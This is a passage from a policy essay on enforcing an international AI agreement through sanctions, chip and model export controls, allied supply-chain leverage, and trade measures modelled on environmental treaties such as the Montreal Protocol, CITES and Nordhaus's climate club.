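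The restored sanctions did not bring Iran back within the old limits, and by March 2026 it was at war with the United States and Israel. According to another Steptoe update, Washington added a campaign of financial sanctions called "Economic Fury", meant to last until the two sides agreed on a framework for ending the war. In July, Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) judged that Iran did not trust the United States to deliver the relief it promised, and preferred to keep control of the Strait of Hormuz as lasting leverage. Iran's distrust made the sanctions much less useful as a bargaining tool.

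An AI treaty with a similar mechanism would need to say who may trigger it, and whether a member that is itself accused of a breach may do so. It should avoid an expiry date. The resolution behind the Iranian snapback was due to end in October 2025, so the Europeans had to use the power by then or lose it. The likely target would also have to accept the mechanism beforehand, which is harder to achieve. Iran did so under heavy pressure, whereas the United States or China would have to do so voluntarily.

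### When the target is a great power

In most sanctions cases, a large economy has targeted a much smaller one. In half the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was at least about 105 times as large as the target's. They found that relative size made little difference to success, even when the ratio was ten or less. This finding may not apply to an AI coalition, because its economic size relative to the target's would be far outside the usual range.

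The United States currently has roughly 26 percent of world GDP and China roughly 17 percent. A middle-power coalition that just met its 20 percent threshold would have a smaller economy than the United States and a slightly larger one than China. If every country except the target took part, the senders' combined economy would be about three times the size of the American economy, or five times the size of the Chinese one. The United States was among the senders in 140 of the 204 cases, so a coalition acting against it would lack the country that has usually led.

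Few sanctions cases have had a great power as the target, and they are mostly discouraging. Hufbauer and colleagues found only one in which sanctions alone made major powers abandon a military adventure. In 1956 Britain and France, together with Israel, invaded Egypt after it had nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain needed a loan because it was running out of foreign reserves, and the United States blocked the loan until Britain agreed to withdraw. When the United States stopped selling grain to the Soviet Union in 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina and others sold it grain instead, and the Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan.

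Britain gave way at Suez partly because it was friendly with the United States and needed its money. Across the dataset, sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases when relations had been cordial and in 19 percent when they had been hostile, and seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved force or the threat of it. A coalition of American allies trying to restrain Washington would also be dealing with a friend, but today the allies mostly depend on the United States rather than the reverse. Chip-making machines are an important exception.

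Suppliers of a scarce good have occasionally imposed sanctions on a superpower. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters embargoed the United States because it was arming Israel. Oil companies largely got around the embargo by redirecting cargoes from elsewhere, but the exporters also cut production, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The United States worked harder to get Israel to withdraw from some of the territory it held, but continued to support Israel. The exporters lifted the embargo after five months with most of their demands unmet.

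An embargo can also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil to make it stop its conquests in Asia. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had stocks for perhaps two years. Its leaders could withdraw from China, wait while the stocks ran down, or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose to seize the oil fields, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. A superpower cut off from new AI chips could face a similar choice, and could try to seize Taiwan, where most of the factories that make them are, before its own stock ran down.

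## Export controls on chips and models as a means of enforcement

A chip embargo would work more slowly than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Japan's oil stocks shrank every day because its ships and aircraft burned the oil, but a country that violated an AI agreement would keep the chips it already owned, and most of them would run for years. Whether an embargo would be enough to enforce the agreement depends on how hard the embargoed chips are to replace and how much computing the forbidden work needs.

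### Who makes the chips

Most companies design advanced chips with American software. To turn a design into a chip, a lithography machine projects light in the pattern of the circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the silicon. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer circuits.

ASML sells two kinds of machine that matter for AI. Its DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Its EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and make later generations. The Japanese company Nikon also makes DUV immersion machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

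TSMC fabricates the processors and does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds them data. The United States has some leverage over every stage of production.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What the United States holds over them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | US law |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | An American licence, and a light source made in San Diego |
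| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | American machines and software in its factories; Taiwan's defence |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | American machines; South Korea's defence; US law over Micron |

A violator could not quickly copy this chain. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, describes the obstacles to copying an EUV machine. The machine's light source contains more than 450,000 parts and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML also stations engineers in its customers' factories, because some repairs require skills that people learn only on the job.

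### What a cut-off does

A full embargo would hurt the violator in stages. Its companies could lose access to rented computers and foreign AI models within a day. Factories that relied on foreign engineers and spare parts would probably have trouble within months. The lack of new chips would hold back new data centres over the following year or two. The lack of new lithography machines would hurt last, because the installed ones would keep printing chips.

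Losing access to new chips would be disastrous for a state in an AI race. Suppose two rival states each own a million AI chips, a tenth of which fail every year. If the coalition cuts off one state's supply while the other keeps buying and doubles its stock every year, after three years the first will have 729,000 chips and the second will have 8 million.

But suppose the first state only wants to finish one forbidden project that its million chips can handle. After three years it has lost just over a quarter of its computing capacity. If better algorithms have meanwhile cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, its remaining chips can do about twenty times as much useful work as the original million could at the start.

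An embargo hurts its target mainly by making it fall behind rivals that keep buying and building. But the members of an AI agreement would have promised not to race, so a violator might stay ahead of them for years with old chips.

### The controls on China since 2022

The American effort to keep advanced chips from China is the closest thing to a test of such controls. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment to make them. A year later, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment rules, and a companion rule tightened the limits on chips.

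The tightening was necessary because the first rules had defined the banned chips by their performance, and Nvidia had responded by selling China slightly weaker ones. The Bureau judged these nearly as good for training AI, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model of May 2024 on chips it had stockpiled before the first controls. It trained its better-known R1 model on chips that remained legal until October 2023. Because DeepSeek had a stockpile and could still buy the weaker chips for a year, the controls did not stop it from building strong models more than two years later. It might have done better still with unlimited chips, so the controls may still have had some effect.

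American policy then changed several times. Nvidia had designed another weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in August agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. Meanwhile Chinese officials were discouraging companies there from buying the H20, and an embargo can lose its value if the target would rather not depend on the goods.

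Smugglers also supplied China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips the year before, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the trade. In November 2026, Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* said that Trump had ordered a crackdown on suspected smugglers for the third time that year, and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly opposed it. If officials in the government that designed the controls disagree about enforcing them, a group of thirty governments would probably find it harder to agree on enforcement.

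China has also been making its own chips. By 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei without EUV machines, by exposing each wafer several times with DUV light. This is slower and wastes more chips, and public estimates of China's output differ widely. But American officials took Huawei's Ascend AI chips seriously enough to warn companies in May 2025 that using them risked breaking US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Four years of controls have given China the time and motive to build a substitute, and a government planning to break an AI agreement would have the same motive from the day it signed.

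### Cutting off rented chips and models

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. Until recently, American rules mostly allowed this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

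The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced on 15 November that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for significant computing power applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

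The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly to stop resale, but exempts American companies there. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement would also need to threaten to punish governments that don't enforce its penalties. The United States can make such a threat alone because so many chips depend on American technology.

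The fastest cut-off so far involved models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for all customers the same day.

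According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department issued the order after another American company reportedly warned officials about a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order was unrelated to any agreement. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The order's legal basis is uncertain because the department had never before treated a model as a controlled item, or access to one as an export.

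The order shows that a government can cut off a company's models in hours, far faster than any chip embargo could take effect. But the method can be blunt, since American hospitals and Japanese banks lost access along with any intended target. A coalition that did this to a large country would annoy many of its own companies. Cutting off access would also do little to stop a forbidden training run, which does not depend on a foreign chatbot. It could not recall models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can keep a copy.

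### What allies are able and willing to ban

An American ban on selling chip-making equipment to China would have had limited effect if China could have bought the same machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. In June the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines, and Japan introduced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year.

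The two governments could do this under existing law. The EU's export rules let a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a foreign trade law that dates from 1949. But CSIS found that most allies lack three powers that the United States uses constantly:

- The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- Country-wide controls ban certain sales to everyone in a country, whoever the buyer is.
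- The foreign direct product rule claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In a version from December 2024 it reaches chip-making equipment that contains any chip made with American machines, which in practice means almost all of it.

These gaps matter for an AI agreement because a coalition would need to quickly cut off one country from goods that might not be on any list. CSIS also concluded that missing powers were only part of the explanation, since the allies could have done more with the powers they had. Coalition members could pass the necessary laws in advance, as Trager and colleagues proposed for trade bans, but ensuring that governments are willing to use them would be harder.

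The existing international bodies would not help much. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, adds items only by consensus, usually once a year, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years. Under its founding document, the arrangement also will not be directed against any state. A coalition could use it to agree on a list before anyone had cheated, but not to punish a violator. Similar groups cover nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology.

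CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, was better suited to enforcement because its members had a common adversary and each could block another's sale of a listed item. But it had no power to fine anyone and still depended on the United States for punishment. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway helped sell the Soviet Union precision milling machines that American officials believed had made its submarines quieter. Japan and Norway took action against the companies, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

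The American approach to allies has since become more formal. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would give allies a set period to match American controls on chip-making equipment. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

### Whether a rivalry control can become a sanction

The controls on China target its progress in AI, so they are not yet a sanction. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up.

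In the repeated game, an export control gives China more reason to comply only if the control depends on whether China complies. A government complies if it gives next year a weight of at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for cheating, *R* for mutual compliance and *P* for collapse. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4. If a control lowers China's payoff by 2 a year whatever China does, the payoffs become 3, 1 and −1, and the fraction is still 2/4. If the United States instead lifted the control while China complied and restored it after a breach, the payoffs would be 5, 3 and −1. The fraction would fall to 2/6, so China would comply even if it valued next year only a third as much as this one.

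Events in 2025 suggest that a control imposed for rivalry can sometimes serve as a reward. In April China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, which are used in cars, weapons and electronics, and several carmakers soon had to halt production. In late September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China replied in October with much broader rare-earth controls, which also covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese material, much as the American rule covers some foreign-made chips.

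Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) records that the United States suspended its new ownership rule until 10 November 2026. The United States eased a security control in return for a trade concession, and it also eased controls on the H20 and H200 chips in return for a share of the sales revenue.

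So the United States can lift these controls when it gets something it wants, and in principle it could do so in exchange for compliance with an AI agreement. But China would have to believe this, and it has seen the same chip banned, allowed and taxed within five months. By November 2026 Washington was accusing Beijing of failing to honour the truce, according to Business Today. China's doubts would resemble Iran's after 2018. An agreement could reduce them by naming the controls that the United States would lift and the inspectors' finding that would lead it to reimpose them.

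Ten governments signed a declaration under the Pax Silica initiative on 15 November. In the State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories affirm that protecting sensitive technologies is a shared task, support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", and propose five working groups, but they set no common penalties. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, notes that the declaration defines the danger as the acquisition of these technologies by "hostile actors". That wording describes who a buyer is, but a sanction would need to describe what the buyer did. China's foreign ministry objected to countries "forming exclusive groupings".

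Pax Silica could still become useful for enforcement. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, citing the Financial Times, says that the signatories plan a joint list of critical technologies, which a future agreement could adopt. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the ten signatories, although the Dutch were reportedly about to sign. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, also reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and centred on the United States. A group led by the United States could help to punish China for breaking an agreement, but could hardly punish the United States itself.

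### How much leverage ASML gave the Dutch

The Netherlands controls the best-known chokepoint in the chip industry, so its talks with the United States are a good test of how much bargaining power such control gives a country. Dylan concluded from interviews that the Dutch government would not have restricted DUV machines when it did if the United States had not pressured it. The restrictions were expensive because China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, up from 14 percent in 2022.

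The American controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers first, and officials described this as proof that they were sharing the burden. The Dutch restrictions came months later, and licences let ASML keep delivering. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. Although this looks like a Dutch success, Dylan concludes that the two governments had agreed the schedule in advance and that the volume of sales surprised the Dutch government, which revoked some of the licences in January 2024 after American complaints.

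The United States could have imposed controls on ASML's exports without Dutch agreement from the start. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts, and in September 2024 the Dutch adopted matching controls, which brought the licensing back under Dutch law. One former American official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". The former American officials interviewed most often said they held back to preserve alliances. Some worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

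Dylan derives three conditions for real leverage from this. The leading power must have no easy substitute. Losing the supply must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the supplier. And the supplier must be able to survive the leading power's retaliation long enough for the pressure to work. ASML meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. The Dutch could cause great damage by stopping deliveries of EUV machines, but ASML depends on American parts, and the United States could also retaliate through finance or defence.

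This evidence has limits. The officials served a president who valued alliances, and a less patient administration might have pressed harder. The Dutch were also arguing over one company's sales to China. A Dutch cabinet that believed its country's survival was at stake might accept losses it would never accept for ASML's revenue, and advocates of a middle-power coalition rely on governments holding that belief.

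Allies can also do better when they object together, especially if American companies agree with them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Nvidia was on the allies' side because they wanted to buy more American chips, though, and it would not be if they were trying to make the United States stop a training run.

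Joining American initiatives does not seem to give countries much protection from export controls either. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates all signed the November declaration. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule announced the same day requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and, with some exceptions, to the Emirates. The rule also denies a favourable status to chip designers based in Israel.

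### What a coalition could withhold from the United States

If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Virginia, Taiwan and South Korea could do the most damage soonest by withholding finished processors and memory, since Nvidia owns no leading chip factories. New American AI chips would become scarce within months. TSMC's plants in Arizona, Intel's factories and Micron's memory would make up part of the loss, and the United States could seize or take control of any plant on its soil.

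The Netherlands could block exports of new EUV machines and stop the servicing of installed ones. Blocking new machines would limit the growth of chip production over several years, because ASML makes only about 70 a year. Stopping servicing would work faster, but it would also hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea if the coalition applied it there. Germany has similar leverage because Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors, and Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive coatings that factories use.

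If all the suppliers cut these supplies off, they could badly hold back the American AI industry, although American data centres already have the world's largest stock of AI chips. The United States could retaliate by withholding design software, light sources and its own AI models from the coalition. The order concerning Anthropic showed that the United States could cut off foreign users of a leading model in an afternoon.

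China's rare-earth controls are the best evidence that a supplier can make the United States change course. China meets all three of Dylan's conditions better than the Netherlands does. American manufacturers had no quick substitute, the lost exports were small for China, and it could withstand tariffs and export bans long enough to bargain. The truce came about three weeks after the October controls, but the controls probably don't fully explain it, because China also made concessions and tariffs were part of the negotiations.

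This suggests that middle powers could put serious pressure on the United States or China mainly if the other joined them. Restricting both rare earths and EUV machines would threaten far more of the American economy than restricting either alone. But the coalition would then look like it was taking one superpower's side in a rivalry, and its other members would have to trust a government that might be the next violator. China's record is not encouraging. When the Netherlands was considering tighter controls in 2022, the Chinese ambassador warned publicly that China would not simply "swallow" them.

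### When a violation needs fewer chips

All these forms of leverage assume that a forbidden project needs a large number of chips. In the Existential Risk Observatory paper *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what happens as that number falls. They divide chip control into three parts: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding hidden chips.

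Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They stress that the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may see more. They also think deliberate concealment could hide larger sites, perhaps up to 100,000 chips.

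How much a small site could do depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The table shows roughly how long a site would take to reach three limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in different proposals, if an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. MIRI's draft has the lowest limit.

| H100 chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
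|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a limit of 10^27 operations, a violator needs a site so large that it would be difficult to hide and expensive to replace. With a limit of 10^24, a thousand chips are enough, and satellites would probably miss them. Even the American rule on rented computing would not catch every violation, since a data centre just under its threshold of about 750 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in under six weeks.

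As algorithms improve, dangerous systems need less computing, which moves them towards the left of the table. If the computing needed fell to a third of its previous level every year, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The agreement would have to lower its limit to keep up, and export controls would then become weaker. A violator could do the forbidden work with chips it already had, so refusing to sell it more would hardly delay it. The coalition would also have to restrict sales of ordinary chips in ordinary quantities to many more countries, the kind of expansion that strained CoCom.

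There would also be more possible violators. A thousand H100s cost perhaps $30 million, which most governments and many companies can afford. Sanctions are more likely to work against a middle-sized state than against a superpower, but the coalition might have to impose them often, and its members would suffer economic losses each time.

Controls on chip factories should remain effective longer. Nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because the work is too large and complex. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to change if weaker chips become good enough, but a hidden factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. They therefore emphasize tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If members did this from the start, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before then.

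Epoch AI, a research organisation, has counted some 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace about 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could find the owners of many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Each year without tracking adds more chips that a later agreement would have to find and that an embargo could no longer keep from a violator.

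## Trade measures in environmental treaties and their legality

Export controls stop a violator from buying what it needs. A coalition can also refuse the goods a country sells, or stop all trade with it in certain products. Members of environmental treaties have used such measures for decades against both countries that broke the rules and countries that never joined.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

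The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps protect it, so each had an incentive to keep using CFCs while others gave them up. Production could also move to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to a trade ban. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. A country that stayed out could keep its CFC factories but would lose the members as customers and suppliers. The ban also protected members' industries from losing production to non-members, so outsiders had good reason to believe the members would impose it.

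Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from trading the affected goods with each of the others, and giving up CFCs costs a country 3. Treaty members and outsiders do not trade these goods with each other. The example leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer because it reaches everyone.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 7 |
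| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

Once seven countries have joined, each of the other three is better off joining too. But no country wants to be among the first. The Protocol therefore had a minimum participation rule, and took effect only after at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A government could ratify early and have no obligations until enough others had ratified.

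Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, say that the negotiators set this minimum with the tipping point in mind. They also cite Ulrich Wagner's finding that ratification by some countries caused others to ratify. The proposed middle-power agreement on AI has a similar rule, but its threshold is only 20 percent of world GDP and population. The agreement could take effect while outsiders still had four-fifths of the world economy to trade with, so it would probably be well short of a tipping point.

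According to Barrett, members never had to impose the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because the threat was enough. South Korea, which had its own CFC industry, joined in 1992. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties but followed the protocol's limits, partly to avoid the ban.

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Rich countries paid developing countries' costs of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Substitutes for CFCs were affordable, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell them. Nvidia and OpenAI have no obvious replacement to sell if a treaty stops the largest training runs.

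Money also mattered when a powerful member failed to comply. In 1995 Russia admitted it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports to a few former Soviet neighbours, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia was poor at the time and the factories had little strategic value, so a similar offer would be much less likely to persuade a government close to building superintelligence.

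### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam manufacturers in China, and most of those it spoke to admitted using CFC-11.

The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China. Air samples from South Korea and Japan suggested that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The estimated global increase was 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year.

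The researchers' 2019 article in The Conversation said that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level. The other members of the Protocol raised the matter at their meetings but never formally found China in breach or restricted its trade. Any influence sanctions had came only from the distant possibility that they would be used.

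Publicity and domestic policing worked in this case. But the culprits seem to have been private firms that broke Chinese law to save money on a chemical, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. The case is therefore good evidence that these methods can work against rogue companies, but it gives little indication of whether they would work against a government that orders a violation itself.

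Detection was also easier than it would be for AI, because CFC-11 escapes into the air and drifts across borders, where neighbouring countries can measure it, but it still took about five years. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that scientists could not locate the remaining emissions and calls for closer tracking of the supply chain.

### Nordhaus's climate club

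The Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had no trade measures. Under its main penalty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett notes that the country could negotiate a generous limit for that period first, or miss the target again and carry the penalty forward indefinitely. Canada was far over its limit and left in 2012 without penalty. An AI treaty would be equally weak if it punished an illegal training run by lowering the violator's limit for the following year.

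The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger arrangement in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions, which each can apply through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution producing them caused. Nordhaus modelled this for 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

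| Carbon price | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with membership shifting |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with membership shifting |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all 15 |

In one of his examples, the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries are members, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $15.6 billion a year on trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it can then charge the tariff on others. Overall, the tariff makes joining $44.1 billion a year better than staying out.

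The tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it. A large importer that charges a small tariff can push down the price foreign sellers receive, so the country gains more than its buyers lose. This largely removes the second-order free-rider problem, because members would want to punish outsiders anyway.

But the table also shows that a tariff fails as the treaty becomes more demanding. In the model, a carbon price of $100 requires emissions cuts four times as deep as a price of $25. The cost rises roughly with the square of the cut, so it is about 16 times as high, but the penalty for staying out doesn't rise with the cost. Downs and colleagues made the same point about demanding treaties in general.

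An AI agreement that bound a superpower would be an extreme case. The American trade loss of $15.6 billion was about 0.1 percent of GDP in 2011, whereas success in the earlier example of a forbidden AI project was worth 10 percent of GDP a year. A coalition could raise its tariffs, but above a certain level they hurt the countries that charge them, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem.

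Nordhaus assumes that countries first amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid outsiders to retaliate. The main criticism, from Barrett and Dannenberg, is that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since a country refrains from imposing tariffs only because it expects the same restraint from others. If outsiders can retaliate, the best case in their model resembles the CFC example, with two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. If the gains from trade are too small, a country is always better off staying out.

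They tested this with groups of five people who could contribute to a common good and voted four times on whether to link it to trade. In some groups a single vote was enough to impose the link, much as one country can impose a tariff on its own. These groups usually tried the link immediately, but when the gains from trade were relatively small, cooperation failed about half the time. Groups seldom recovered from a failure.

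Other groups could adopt the link only by a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute. At first only 40 to 50 percent of these groups adopted it, but those that did contributed almost everything they could. Majority voting without the commitment to contribute did no better than letting one player decide. This suggests that an AI coalition should wait to adopt such a link until enough members have bound themselves, although waiting is riskier when a rival may be months from success.

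Nordhaus warned that his proposal for a climate club could endanger the open trading system. He also left out catastrophic thresholds, where damage becomes unlimited once total emissions pass some level, and said they would raise different problems for club design. A club that persuaded 13 of 15 regions to join would be a great success for the climate but might achieve little for AI if the United States were one of the two outside.

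### Who was hit in the wildlife and tuna cases

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) controls trade in listed animals and plants through permits. If a country repeatedly breaks the rules, or never passes the laws needed to carry them out, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that all members stop trading listed species with it. In recent years a few dozen countries, most of them poor, have been under some suspension.

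These suspensions often work quickly against countries that want to trade. The committee called for one against Thailand in 1991, and Thailand passed a new wildlife law the next year. Italy faced one in 1992 and had it lifted after tightening its controls, so being wealthy does not by itself protect a country. In 2023 the committee acted against Mexico for failing to protect a rare fish, the totoaba, and lifted the suspension within weeks, after Mexico produced a better plan. All three governments only had to improve their laws, plans or policing, and they had no strategic reason to refuse.

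Stronger states have generally fared better under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). In 1993 its Standing Committee criticised both China and Taiwan over trade in tiger parts and rhinoceros horn, and the United States threatened both with trade measures. In 1994 the United States banned wildlife imports from Taiwan alone. In 2018 the committee found that Japan had broken the convention by landing sei whale meat from the high seas. Japan stopped the landings and avoided a suspension, then left the International Whaling Commission and hunted sei whales in its own waters.

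The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas used heavier penalties. From 1997 its members banned imports of Atlantic bluefin tuna from Belize and Honduras, whose flags foreign owners used to avoid catch limits. They then added Panama, and later Equatorial Guinea, which was a member. They also banned imports of other tuna species from countries such as Cambodia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Japan bought most of the world's bluefin, so its participation gave the bans force. The members' own fleets gained when competitors lost their market.

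Panama removed offending boats from its register and regained access, but owners could register their boats in another country. The commission therefore began listing individual vessels as well as countries. An AI developer might likewise move its legal headquarters, though moving a large data centre would be much harder.

The European Union exceeded its bluefin limit by a wide margin in 2007. The other members let it repay the excess out of later quotas and did not ban its tuna. In 2008, an independent review commissioned by the tuna body called the management of the eastern bluefin fishery an "international disgrace". It was partly fair to treat the EU more leniently than Belize, whose tuna the members banned, because the EU reported its catch and accepted the repayment. Still, it is hard to imagine the members closing their markets to the EU.

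Outsiders can also avoid a treaty's trade restrictions if they are important enough. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste all restrict trade with non-members, though in different ways. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, but it still trades waste with other rich countries because the convention lets members make separate agreements with outsiders. An AI treaty with the same option would let the United States negotiate exemptions one country at a time.

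However, the United States has sometimes given way to a threatened trade penalty. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as Florida citrus fruit, to begin in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline, after about 20 months. Dropping them was a much smaller concession than ending a leading AI programme would be for a later president.

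### What the law of countermeasures allows

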